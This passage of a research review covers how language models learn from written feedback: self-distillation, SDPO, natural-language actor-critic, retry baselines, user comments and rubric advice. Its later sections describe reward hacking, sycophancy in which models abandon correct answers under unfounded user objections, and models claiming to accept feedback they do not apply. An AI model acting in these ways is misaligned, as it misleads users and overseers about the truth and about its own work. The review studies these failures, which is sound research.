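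But the same critique also listed every cell on the route to the destination. In a mathematics example, the critique corrected an addition and stated the final answer. These are demonstrations as much as criticisms, and they come from a model with about 30 times as many parameters as the student. The student had to learn something general, since it was tested on new puzzles without help. But none of the baselines in the table trained the student on the teacher's solutions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from criticism and how much from access to a stronger model.

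Another experiment replaced each critique with one sentence telling the model whether its previous answer was correct. Self-distillation then did clearly worse on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so a second try with a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't account for the results. With multi-turn GRPO, the change made little difference to first attempts at Knights and Knaves, as one would expect if critiques barely affect first attempts under that method.

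*LETI* (2024), an earlier study of code generation, also compared textual with binary feedback. Training with textual feedback reached the same performance as training with binary feedback in fewer than half as many steps.

### Marking every token in hindsight

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) presents self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which, unlike the methods so far, does not need the model to write a revision. SDPO shows the model the feedback and has it re-read its original attempt.

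In one example from the SDPO paper, the user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*, and the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." SDPO adds this feedback to the prompt and recomputes the probability of each token in the original answer. Most tokens are about as probable as before, but the `+ 1` is much less probable.

Each token's advantage is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the feedback to its probability without it. Suppose the model gives `+` a probability of 0.8 without the feedback and 0.1 with it. The advantage is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1. A closing bracket in the same place might go from 0.1 to 0.8 and get +2.1, even though the model never wrote it. SDPO therefore concentrates the correction on the mistake and indicates what should replace it, whereas GRPO penalises every token equally. SDPO takes little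 extra time, because scoring an existing answer is much faster than generating a new one.

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with runtime errors and failed tests as feedback. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9 per cent before training, 41.2 per cent after GRPO and 48.8 per cent after SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. When the model was instead fine-tuned on the correct answers it wrote after seeing feedback, much as in imitation learning from language feedback, it solved 42.7 per cent.

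The gain could come from the extra information in the feedback or from assigning blame more finely, token by token. To separate these effects, the researchers averaged SDPO's advantages over each answer, so that every token in an answer got the same advantage. This version did worse than full SDPO but still beat GRPO, so both effects contribute.

SDPO's feedback can also include a sample solution, which is another attempt from the same group that passed. Error messages alone brought the model to 39.9 per cent and sample solutions alone to 42.6 per cent, while the two together reached 48.3 per cent. On science questions and tool use, where the only external feedback was a score, SDPO averaged 70.2 per cent using sample solutions from the group, against 66.6 per cent for GRPO, though it scored below GRPO on some tasks, including biology. Part of SDPO's success therefore doesn't depend on criticism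 in words, because comparing a failure with a success on the same problem can also show a model where it went wrong.

SDPO relies entirely on the model's ability to interpret feedback. A weak model may fail to identify which token caused an error message, and its probabilities then shift in the wrong places. GRPO's signal is crude, but it comes from the actual reward and points in the right direction on average. SDPO has no such guarantee, and any errors in interpreting the feedback become part of the training target. SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B and only slightly better with Qwen3-0.6B. Mixing the two signals, with 90% of the weight on GRPO, helped Qwen3-0.6B but slightly hurt the performance of larger models.

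The teacher also changes during training, because it shares the student's weights. When Hübotter and colleagues let it change freely, training eventually collapsed, with a best score of 36.1 per cent. Freezing the teacher at its starting weights gave 48.8 per cent, and letting it follow the student slowly gave about 50. Slow updates work best because the teacher gets better at using feedback as the student improves.

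### Critiques that forecast, for long tasks

All these experiments involve one answer to one problem. An agent handling a customer's complaint may take dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it succeeded, and the step that went wrong may not produce an error message.

Reinforcement learning has an old method for this, called *actor-critic*. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates the value of each one, meaning the total reward that should follow from it. The actor can then learn from the estimate without waiting for the task to end. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the critic writes its estimate as text. It predicts what will probably happen after an action, then explains whether the action was good.

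To avoid playing out many complete conversations from every step, Hong and colleagues train the forecasts by adapting the Bellman backup, a standard technique that corrects each prediction with a slightly later one. Suppose an agent refunds an order without checking the customer's identity. The model first forecasts the outcome of that action. It then receives the actual next step, perhaps a confirmation from the database, and makes a second forecast from there. The method merges the actual next step and the second forecast into one description, and trains the model to produce that description at the earlier point. If the second forecast is that the task will fail because the agent broke a rule, the model learns to predict that failure one step earlier. Over many examples, the prediction moves back to the action that caused the failure.

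The model reads the critique, rewrites the action (for example, to ask for identification first), and is then fine-tuned to choose the rewritten action without the critique. One language model fills every role, with different prompts. Unlike the MBPP experiment, this objective has no test to confirm that the rewritten action is better, so a confident but mistaken forecast could train the model to choose a worse action.

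The researchers tested the method on τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers, uses a database and must follow company rules. The table shows the share of 500 new retail scenarios that each trained model handled correctly.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | QwQ-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 32% | 49% |
| PPO, which also learns a numerical value estimate | 31% | 52% |
| Self-distillation from other attempts | 24% | 35% |
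| Text values used only to rank actions | 29% | 51% |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic | 42% | 56% |

The version in the fourth row also learns text values, but it uses them only to rank several sampled actions, then imitates the top-ranked one. Using the same kind of text to rewrite the action did 13 points better with the smaller model and 5 points better with the larger one. This suggests that the explanation helped beyond the verdict it contained.

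The text critic predicted success less accurately than a numerical critic. Hong and colleagues converted its critiques into predicted chances of success and compared them with the results in retail scenarios. The predictions accounted for 33 per cent of the variation in results, against 41 per cent for the numerical critic and 18 per cent for an untrained text critic. A less accurate assessment can apparently be more useful if the agent can learn from it what to do differently.

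The self-distillation row shows a variant of SDPO. It performed poorly, but it had only four other attempts at the task to learn from, with no error messages or solutions. Hong and colleagues note that self-distillation usually needs privileged information and works best on single-turn problems. Their method had no advantage on mathematics, where the whole solution counts as one action, so there are no later steps to forecast. With QwQ-32B it scored 72.7 per cent, slightly below PPO's 73.4.

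The method can also reuse old data, because it learns from single steps that needn't come from the current policy. Drawing half of each training batch from stored data halved the number of new attempts and left the retail scores at 39 and 58 per cent. Needing fewer new attempts matters for agents because running long tasks is often the most expensive part of training.

### Rewriting the prompt instead

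A developer can also use critiques to improve the model's input text instead of its weights. In Feedback Descent, a 2025 method by Lee, Boen and Finn, a model compares two versions of a text, such as a prompt, and uses comments on them to write a better one. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also improves prompts by reflecting on results, which can outperform reinforcement learning, according to its paper's title. The improved prompt is readable and works even with models whose weights the developer can't access.

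Song and colleagues compared their methods with Feedback Descent, which rewrites the prompt, using the same 8-billion-parameter student. On LitBench, the rewritten prompt raised the score for stories from 4.20 to 8.25, well above GRPO and not far below self-distillation. On WritingBench, which covers many kinds of writing besides stories, the score fell from 5.71 to 5.30. On Knights and Knaves, it went from 5.8 to 5.5 per cent. A good prompt can bring out a style of writing that the model already has, but apparently no prompt the method found could make this model solve the puzzles.

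This was a limited test of prompt optimisation. Song and colleagues wrote their own version of Feedback Descent because no public code existed. They ran it for five rounds with between 20 and 200 training examples, depending on the task, and report that more examples made no meaningful difference. A stronger model might also have followed a better prompt on the puzzles.

Hübotter and colleagues compared feedback in the prompt with feedback in the weights more directly. They gave Qwen3-8B up to 2,750 attempts at each of nine programming problems that it almost never solved. In one condition, feedback from earlier attempts accumulated in the prompt, with the oldest dropping out when space ran short. In the other, SDPO used the feedback to update the weights after every 16 attempts. The model found a solution in 35.6 per cent of runs with feedback in the prompt and 53.2 per cent with SDPO. It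 also found one in 41.5 per cent of runs made up of independent attempts with no feedback, so a long record of past errors in the prompt may have hindered it.

On most of the hard problems in this experiment, the model never produced a correct answer right after one round of feedback, so there was no correct revision to imitate and every reward was 0. SDPO could still make progress because each error message slightly changed the probabilities of particular tokens, and the model made its next attempts with those changed probabilities. The size of SDPO's advantage is uncertain because there were only nine problems. Only SDPO solved one of them, and it took 321 attempts.

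## Which kinds of feedback help most, and how much is just another try?

Extra attempts alone can produce large gains, so experiments on feedback need a baseline in which the model retries without it. If a model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time, five independent attempts will include at least one success 83 per cent of the time. The gain from extra attempts can be larger than the gain from feedback, as it was in Hübotter and colleagues' test on hard programming problems.

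### Ten attempts, with and without a teacher

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models to separate the effect of feedback from that of another try. The models had between 1 billion and 120 billion parameters, and each served as both student and teacher. The four verifiable tasks were Omni-MATH (olympiad-level mathematics), Codeforces (competitive programming), Linguini (language puzzles with unfamiliar rules) and ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles with rules to infer from a few examples).

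The student had up to ten attempts at each problem, and the episode ended as soon as it answered correctly. After a wrong answer, the teacher had to point out the most important mistake without revealing the final answer, which the teacher didn't know either. On Codeforces and ARC-AGI, the teacher also saw an automatic report of how the attempt had failed.

In the retry baseline, the student saw its last attempt and a request to correct it. With self-feedback, the student wrote its own critique. The last row of the table shows results with whichever of the thirteen teachers worked best for each student. The figures are percentages of problems solved within ten attempts, averaged over students, with the gain over the first attempt in brackets.

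| Condition | Omni-MATH | Codeforces | Linguini | ARC-AGI-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retries only | 43.9 (+20.7) | 52.8 (+17.8) | 12.0 (+7.6) | 18.2 (+11.6) |
| Self-feedback | 48.6 (+24.7) | 57.0 (+23.8) | 12.6 (+9.1) | 26.9 (+17.1) |
| Best teacher | 60.5 (+36.9) | 68.7 (+35.1) | 21.6 (+17.6) | 33.2 (+23.1) |

Retries alone produced about half the gain that students made with their best teacher. Without a retry baseline, the whole gain would have appeared to come from feedback.

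Self-feedback added little on average, but its effect varied widely between models. On Omni-MATH, Qwen3.5-9B scored 34.4 per cent with retries and 62.9 per cent with self-feedback, which also helped five other models. Six did worse with their own critiques than with a bare request to try again, including the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, which fell from 67.8 to 61.5 per cent.

The final scores on ARC-AGI exaggerate the benefit of self-feedback. One student, Gemma 4 31B, got about 10 per cent of its first attempts right in the retry condition and 53 per cent in the self-feedback condition, even though it had not yet received any feedback. The gains in brackets are a fairer comparison.

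The last row also somewhat overstates the gain from having a teacher, because it reports the best of thirteen teachers, whose lead is partly luck. Luck might add a few points, but it is unlikely to explain a lead of 10 to 17 points over retries. A more serious concern is that weak students may have improved by using a stronger model's knowledge. On Omni-MATH, the best teacher raised the smallest student, Llama 1B, from 11.1 to 28.3 per cent, but raised GPT-OSS-120B by only 2 points.

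An audit of two of the tasks, with one student, found that at most 5 per cent of comments gave away confidential information that made the problem trivial. But a comment that withholds the final answer can still give the student most of the solution. In a dialogue the paper reproduces, the student had to build a cross from four copies of a shape, and the teacher told it exactly how to rotate each copy.

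The first five attempts produced 71 to 87 per cent of the total gain, and the second attempt by itself produced 31 to 58 per cent. Cupiał and colleagues warn that a big jump at the second attempt can come from corrected formatting rather than better reasoning. This may have happened with Qwen3.5-27B, which rose from about 12 to 62 per cent on Omni-MATH through retries alone.

### The student matters more than the teacher

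Cupiał and colleagues also found that, across the 169 pairs, the student's identity alone accounted for 80 to 96 per cent of the variation in gain, depending on the task, and the teacher's identity alone for 1 to 13 per cent.

These percentages depend on the choice of models. Some students could barely attempt the tasks, and no teacher could help a 1-billion-parameter model much on ARC-AGI. Still, for a given student, the gap between the best and worst teachers averaged 9 to 16 points.

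A model's ability to use feedback also differed from its ability to solve problems without it. On Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B solved 68 per cent of problems at the first attempt and 81 per cent within ten attempts, averaged over all teachers. Gemma 4 31B solved 57.5 per cent at the first attempt and 91 per cent within ten.

The best problem-solvers were also not always the best teachers. In comparisons between two teachers of the same student, the one that was worse at the task produced better results 30 to 41 per cent of the time. Gemma 4 31B's best teacher in both mathematics and programming was Qwen3.5-9B, which has less than a third as many parameters.

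In a further test with the four Gemma models, giving teachers the answer raised the share of Linguini puzzles solved from 19.5 to 46.3 per cent. On ARC-AGI, the share rose only from 36.2 to 40.8 per cent. In mathematics the benefit was small, and a full solution helped no more than the answer alone. The answer apparently helps most when the teacher couldn't otherwise work out what the student had done wrong.

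### Is it better to forget the failed attempt?

The retry baseline in these experiments shows the student its previous answer. For small models, retrying without seeing that answer is a harder baseline to beat.

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested three code models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 cases in which eight earlier programs had all failed. In each condition, the models could write four more programs per case. Fresh attempts solved 26 cases. Showing the model its failed program reduced this to 8. Adding generic bullet points as a placebo raised it to 11, and replacing them with facts from the failed tests raised it to 26, the same as fresh attempts. The facts from the tests evidently helped, but only enough to offset the harm done by showing the failed program.

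*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Seeing their own failed program lowered their scores by 6 to 7 percentage points compared with fresh attempts, and real feedback helped no more than a placebo. At 7 billion parameters, fresh attempts no longer had a clear advantage.

Stronger models can make better use of an error message. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026), three of four models did at least as well repairing their code as making five fresh attempts, and repair used fewer tokens. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter model. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the repairs always used the most probable next token while the fresh attempts used random sampling.

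More detailed feedback doesn't consistently help even strong models. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested several levels of feedback on planning puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking achieved the best result, 68 per cent, with feedback that suggested what to do. With a different prompt, its performance fell steadily as the feedback became more detailed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, saving its progress and repeating the prompt worked as well as any feedback.

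Critiques can also be combined with a model's other failed attempts. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on problems that a model had failed four times out of four. With critiques from a much larger model, it solved 27.6 per cent of them in four more tries. Adding its other failed attempts to the critiques raised this to 30.4 per cent. The small difference between the two conditions suggests that the critiques contributed most of the improvement, though some of it would have happened anyway, since a model that fails four times may succeed on the fifth try.

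### When the teacher knows the answer

A model may do poorly after feedback because the feedback itself was poor. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to rule this out by giving the teacher the correct answer and, where one existed, a worked solution. They tested three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on nine problem sets, again with up to ten attempts.

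After each wrong answer, the student received one of three kinds of feedback. The simplest was the sentence "The answer is wrong!" The second was a critique that the student itself wrote after seeing the correct answer. The third was a critique by GPT-4.1 mini, a stronger teacher that had the same information. A filter masked the final answer in the critiques.

The researchers compared all three kinds only on the Llama models. With critiques from the stronger teacher, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3 per cent on AIME 2024, 26.7 points more than with the bare verdict, though that is a difference of only eight problems. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it reached 96.5 per cent, a lead of 10.6 points. The other two models gained 27 and 33 points on AIME, and 7 and 13 on GPQA. Students in every condition had ten attempts and knew when they were wrong, so extra tries can't explain the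 difference. Song and colleagues found a similar advantage for critiques over verdicts when they used the feedback for training.

Even so, all the models scored lower than they would have if they had applied all the valid feedback. The best models scored 15 to 25 points below that level on AIME and 3 to 8 below it on GPQA. Another model, o4-mini, classified the problems that the two Claude models never solved. In 63 to 100 per cent of these, depending on the model and the problem set, the feedback was clear and accurate but the student failed to apply it. Human checkers agreed with 96 per cent of the classifications they reviewed.

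The shortfall on GPQA is surprising because its questions have four options, so a model that ruled out each rejected option would need at most four attempts. The models often returned to the same one or two wrong choices, perhaps partly because most of them ran without random sampling, which encourages repetition. Gradually adding randomness helped little. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already tried helped more, but the models still fell short of the target.

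Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for this resistance. Models weren't noticeably more resistant on problems that needed more reasoning steps or on questions about well-known subjects. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the resistance didn't come from a few unusually hard ones.

Confidence seems to matter, although the result depends on how one measures it. Jiang and colleagues found that models were harder to correct when their repeated answers to the same question varied less in meaning, as measured by semantic entropy. The average probability of the tokens in a model's first answer didn't predict resistance to correction.

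Over 95 per cent of the time, the models said they understood the feedback and were willing to change their answer. Such statements are poor evidence that a model has used the feedback. In *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026), one model reviews another's mathematics. When the researchers required the solver to acknowledge each critique, the rate at which it neglected them rose from 49 to 79 per cent, and the share of problems it solved fell from 85.2 to 82.5 per cent.

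Jiang and colleagues' design favoured feedback because students received criticism only when their answers were wrong. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) instead told models that their answers were wrong whether or not they were. The models abandoned 22 to 32 per cent of their correct answers and corrected only about 6 per cent of their wrong ones. The usefulness of a bare verdict therefore depends on the accuracy of the checker.

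### Later models and clearer instructions

Claude 3.7 and the Llama models are now well behind the frontier, but later models have some of the same difficulty. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* reports that GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models left many hard reasoning problems unsolved after several turns with a teacher. GPT-5 did consistently better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

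In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that models made much better use of feedback when it was more explicit. They gave 34 models 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics, law and the humanities. Each problem came with a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. In guided refinement, they told the model after each attempt which items it had missed. In self-refinement, the model could revise its answer but received no guidance. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed.

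| Model | First answer | After self-refinement | After guided refinement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

These results are less impressive than they look, because the feedback revealed items from the checklist used for grading. They still help locate the difficulty, since Gemini 2.5 Pro could make most of the corrections once it knew the criteria. It reached 75.8 per cent when it saw the whole checklist but had to work out for itself which items it had missed. When the feedback covered only half of the items, models fixed those and mostly left the rest alone.

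Self-refinement improved scores by at most 2.6 points in RefineBench, whereas retries in Cupiał and colleagues' experiments improved them by as many as 21. This is probably because their students stopped as soon as a program recognised a correct answer. They could never replace it with a worse one, and they could infer from each request to try again that their last answer was wrong. In RefineBench, the model had to judge for itself whether to stop. Much of the benefit of another try therefore depends on having a way to recognise a correct answer.

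A reliable verdict on whether an answer is correct can help more than an explanation. In *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026), GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini commented on each other's work. On easier tasks, their comments helped about as much as verdicts. GPT-5 mini, for example, peaked at 94.4 per cent with comments and 93.0 per cent with verdicts. On harder problems, GPT-5 reached 82.8 per cent with verdicts but 74.5 per cent with comments from GPT-5 mini, whose judgments were less reliable.

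### What users notice

Ordinary users often correct a model during a conversation. Their comments are plentiful and free, but earlier research had found them too noisy to help much. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation was at fault.

The researchers first built a test with known errors. Another model inserted one error into each of a set of good answers, for instance by swapping cause and effect or by deleting the condition from a command so that it would erase every user account. It also wrote a comment like one a user might make. Two models then revised the answers with and without the comments, with the revisions made without comments serving as a retry baseline. The researchers repeated the comparison with 1,000 real comments. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem.

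| Model and data | Without the comment | With the comment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash, inserted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, inserted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real comments | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real comments | 26% | 53% |

The gains on real comments are less certain. The model that judged whether each problem was fixed agreed well with human judges on the inserted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but poorly on real conversations (0.24). The researchers had also removed about half of the real comments because the comments expressed a personal preference, such as wanting a vegan version of a pasta recipe.

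Don-Yehiya and colleagues then selected the cases in which only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem. They showed both revisions to Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked which was better. For revisions by Gemini 3 Flash, it chose the fixed one 55 per cent of the time on inserted errors and 34 per cent of the time on real conversations. On the real conversations, researchers who relied on this judge would have concluded that the comments made the answers worse.

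One explanation is that a model can't easily reward a correction it wouldn't have thought of. To test this, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash judge revisions by the smaller model. Gemini picked the corrected answer 87.7 per cent of the time when it could have fixed the error unaided, and 72.2 per cent of the time when it had needed the comment. So user feedback is most informative about errors that an automatic judge is likely to miss. If a developer uses the judge's preferences as rewards, this information may never reach the model being trained.

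### Advice instead of a score

Essays, recommendations and stories have no answer key, so developers often ask a model to score them from 1 to 10 against a rubric, a list of criteria for the task. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared training on such scores with training on written advice.

In both methods, the same feedback model assessed each response against the same rubric. In the first, it gave a score, which GRPO used as the reward. In the second, it wrote general advice for similar tasks. For a bland chapter on Morocco, for example, the advice was to combine smells, sounds and textures in a scene. A copy of the student received this advice in its prompt, and training moved the student's token probabilities towards those of the copy. This second method resembles SDPO, except that the advice has to be useful beyond the response that prompted it.

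Advice usually helped modestly more than scores. When Qwen3-8B served as its own feedback model, its average on new prompts rose from 78.1 to 79.2 with scores and to 80.0 with advice. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark it hadn't trained on, it beat the reference answers 34.5 per cent of the time before training, 37.3 per cent after training on scores and 40.0 per cent after training on advice. When GPT-4o provided the feedback, scores did better than advice on AlpacaEval, at 38.2 per cent to 37.4.

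Training on scores produced a larger gain than training on advice on the training prompts, but a smaller one on new prompts. Ye and colleagues see this as a sign of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get higher scores without doing better work. They attribute the advantage of advice to how much information it can carry. A score from 1 to 10 can convey at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of text could in principle convey 17,600, although they note that the usable amount may be far smaller.

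Their own tests with a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, complicate this explanation. In each row after the second, the copy of the student saw a different text. The last column shows accuracy at following precise instructions, which the training didn't target.

| Training signal | Score on new prompts | Instruction following |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 64.8 | 68.0 |
| Score from 1 to 10 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
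| One of ten stock directives, such as "Improve factual accuracy" | 66.3 | 68.5 |
| The rubric, with no comment on the response | 68.1 | 65.6 |
| The full critique | 67.9 | 64.6 |
| General advice | 68.6 | 68.8 |

Advice raised the score by 3.8 points and the rubric alone raised it by 3.3, so most of the improvement in this test came from telling the model the criteria rather than from commenting on its writing. The full critique was more detailed than the advice but worked less well. Ye and colleagues suggest that a copy that has just read an evaluation starts to write like an evaluator, and that the student then imitates it. Advice avoided this problem and preserved the model's other skills.

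When the researchers replaced the copy with the latest version of Qwen3-8B after each pass through the data, the score on new prompts rose from 80.0 to 80.7, but instruction following fell from 83.1 to 74.9 per cent. Mixing in general prompts raised instruction following to 79.9 per cent.

GPT-4o wrote the rubrics and judged every result, and differences of a point or less between averages of the best checkpoints are weak evidence. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' findings also call for caution about such judgments. A follow-up, *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026), reports some results on tasks with checkable answers. Training the coach on mathematics also made its advice more useful in text-based games and in following instructions, though the student could still see the advice during these tests.

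### The forms of feedback compared

The table below gives the strongest evidence for each form of feedback and the main way it fails. The studies used different models and tasks, so the figures can't be used to rank the forms. The table omits Socratic questions because none of these experiments isolated their effect.

| Form | What it conveys | Best evidence | Known failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
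| Request to try again | At most, a hint that the last answer was wrong | About half of the gain made with the best teacher (Cupiał and colleagues) | Almost no gain when the model must recognise success itself (Lee and colleagues) |
| Bare verdict | Whether the answer is right | Beat a weaker model's comments on harder problems (*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement*) | When told they were wrong, models gave up 22–32% of correct answers (*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*) |
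| Score from a judge | Overall quality | Raised Qwen3-8B from 78.1 to 79.2 on new prompts (Ye and colleagues) | Larger gains on training prompts than on new ones |
| Test results | What happened when the code ran | 26 cases solved, against 11 with a placebo (İşcan) | No better than fresh attempts for small models |
| Self-critique | The model's own diagnosis | Raised Qwen3.5-9B from 34.4% with retries to 62.9% (Cupiał and colleagues) | Worse than plain retries for six of thirteen models in mathematics |
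| Critique from another model | Where and why the attempt failed | 7 to 33 points better than a verdict on AIME and GPQA (Jiang and colleagues) | Students often fail to apply it, and it may supply much of the solution |
| List of unmet requirements | What the answer still lacks | Raised Claude Opus 4.1 from 18.7% to 98.4% (Lee and colleagues) | Models mostly leave unlisted problems alone |
| User comment | What a person found wrong | 19 to 27 more problems fixed per 100 real comments (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | Many comments are personal preferences, and automatic judges overlook the fixes |
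| General advice | How to do better on similar tasks | Usually beat scores on open-ended tasks (Ye and colleagues) | Small gains, most of which the rubric alone could produce in one test |

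## Can a model learn to accept good criticism and resist bad criticism?

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, student models often failed to apply accurate critiques from a teacher that knew the answer. Models also make the opposite mistake and abandon a correct answer because someone doubts it. Researchers can now train models to make better use of good criticism, but the most common method gives them no practice in rejecting bad criticism.

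### Training a model to use a teacher's comments

*Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, by Klissarov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, treats learning from feedback as a skill that training can improve. The method, reinforcement learning with language feedback, uses problems whose answers a program can check. The student model attempts a problem, and if its answer is right, the exchange ends with a reward of 1. If the answer is wrong, a teacher with the reference solution or the test results comments on the mistake without revealing the answer, and the student tries again. A student that hasn't succeeded by the last permitted turn gets 0.

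The reward depends only on reaching a correct answer, so nobody has to judge how well the student responded to each comment. The teacher can be a copy of the student because its advantage comes from having information the student lacks.

Klissarov and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on olympiad mathematics. On the first attempt, it did about as well as versions trained by imitation or by ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts, but its lead over them grew with each round of feedback. They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder problems. With a teacher's help, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on HardMath2, a set of applied mathematics problems from a graduate course. Ordinary reinforcement learning had improved it only slightly.

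The skill carried over to other subjects. The table shows the percentage of problems that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved with a teacher, after training only on mathematics.

| Task | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With language feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI (grid puzzles) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (language puzzles) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |

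Two thirds of the total gain comes from Linguini, so the transfer to programming and grid puzzles is modest. The researchers also tested the models on ten multi-turn tasks without a teacher, such as poker and Wordle. The trained model beat both comparison models on seven of them and gained about 5 points on average. Most of that gain came from a word-grouping puzzle (53 to 72) and mazes (75 to 87.5). Its code-editing score fell from 21.3 to 18.7.

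Copied answers don't explain these results. A text search and a model judge together flagged the teacher for revealing the solution in only 0.3 per cent of cases in the evaluation. The comments could still be very specific. In one example, the teacher told the student which term to remove from its equation. In another, the untrained model received two specific corrections but repeated its answer exactly each time, the second time without any reasoning. Klissarov and colleagues describe this as a lack of "in-context plasticity", meaning that new information in the conversation doesn't change the model's output. They base the diagnosis on a handful of conversations.

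In a further experiment, they trained the model to predict the teacher's comments as well as to write the student's answers. It made these predictions without seeing the solution, so it had to learn to find the error from the attempt alone. Song and colleagues' critique prediction works in a similar way. After this training, the model can correct itself when no teacher is available. It did even better correcting itself than with a teacher that had the solution, which is surprising because its own comments contain no outside information. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that learning from an external teacher's comments prevents the loops that biased self-feedback often causes.

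### Training a model to ask

A good student also asks for missing information. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, used a similar set-up to encourage this. Social meta-learning, a term from research on children, means learning how to learn from other people.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 2,000 olympiad problems, in conversations of up to four turns. A correct answer on the first turn received about three times the reward of one on the fourth. The trained model kept improving over ten turns of feedback, and the skill transferred between mathematics and programming in both directions. The researchers also trained a control model with ordinary reinforcement learning, giving it four times as many attempts per problem. It did equally well on the first turn but fell behind once feedback began. A stronger teacher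 helped during testing but made much less difference during training, so developers may not need a stronger model as the teacher in training.

Cook and colleagues also tested the model on problems that a simulated user revealed piece by piece. Its score in mathematics rose from 62.7 to 69.9 per cent, compared with 63.7 after ordinary reinforcement learning. In programming, it rose from 51.5 to 54.8. The trained model scored 94.1 per cent when it saw each mathematics problem whole, so receiving the problems in pieces still lowered its score by 24.2 points.

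The model was slow to start asking questions with reinforcement learning alone, so the researchers added an earlier stage called Q-priming. They replaced some of the student's wrong attempts with questions and trained the model to imitate the edited conversations. The model wrote these questions after seeing the problem's solution, so it asked for useful information, and then learned to ask them without seeing the solution. After reinforcement learning, the model was more than five times as likely to ask a clarifying question as before training, and it made far fewer premature attempts.

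In both studies, the teacher had correct information and was trying to help. But a user's objection may be mistaken, so a model that has learned to follow comments needs some way to tell when it is.

### Giving up a correct answer

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five AI assistants they tested. They traced it partly to preference tuning, because people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincing answer that agreed with the user over a correct one.

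Laban and colleagues studied capitulation in their FlipFlop experiment, described in *Are You Sure?* (2023). A model answered a question, a simulated user challenged it, and the model gave a final answer. The challenges ranged from a plain "Are you sure?" to an objection from someone claiming a PhD in linguistics. They contained no evidence about the question, but the models changed answers and became less accurate. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) report in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that chat models in this and other early studies abandoned between 10 and 80 per cent of their correct answers.

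The range is wide partly because the wording matters. SycEval, a sycophancy benchmark, includes both a wrong suggestion within the original question and an objection after the model has answered. Only the suggestion names a wrong answer, so any difference between their effects could come from the naming rather than the timing. To make the comparison fair, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) adds an objection that names the wrong answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) likewise separates the statement that the model is wrong from the answer the user proposes.

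In more recent measurements, how often models give in also depends on what the user says. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in agent settings, "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers, while an explicit false objection changed 15 to 34 per cent. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrongly yielded in 18 per cent of trials. Smaller models can do much worse. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) proposed a wrong answer to four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and asked whether they were sure. The models abandoned between 17 and 74 per cent of their correct answers on average.

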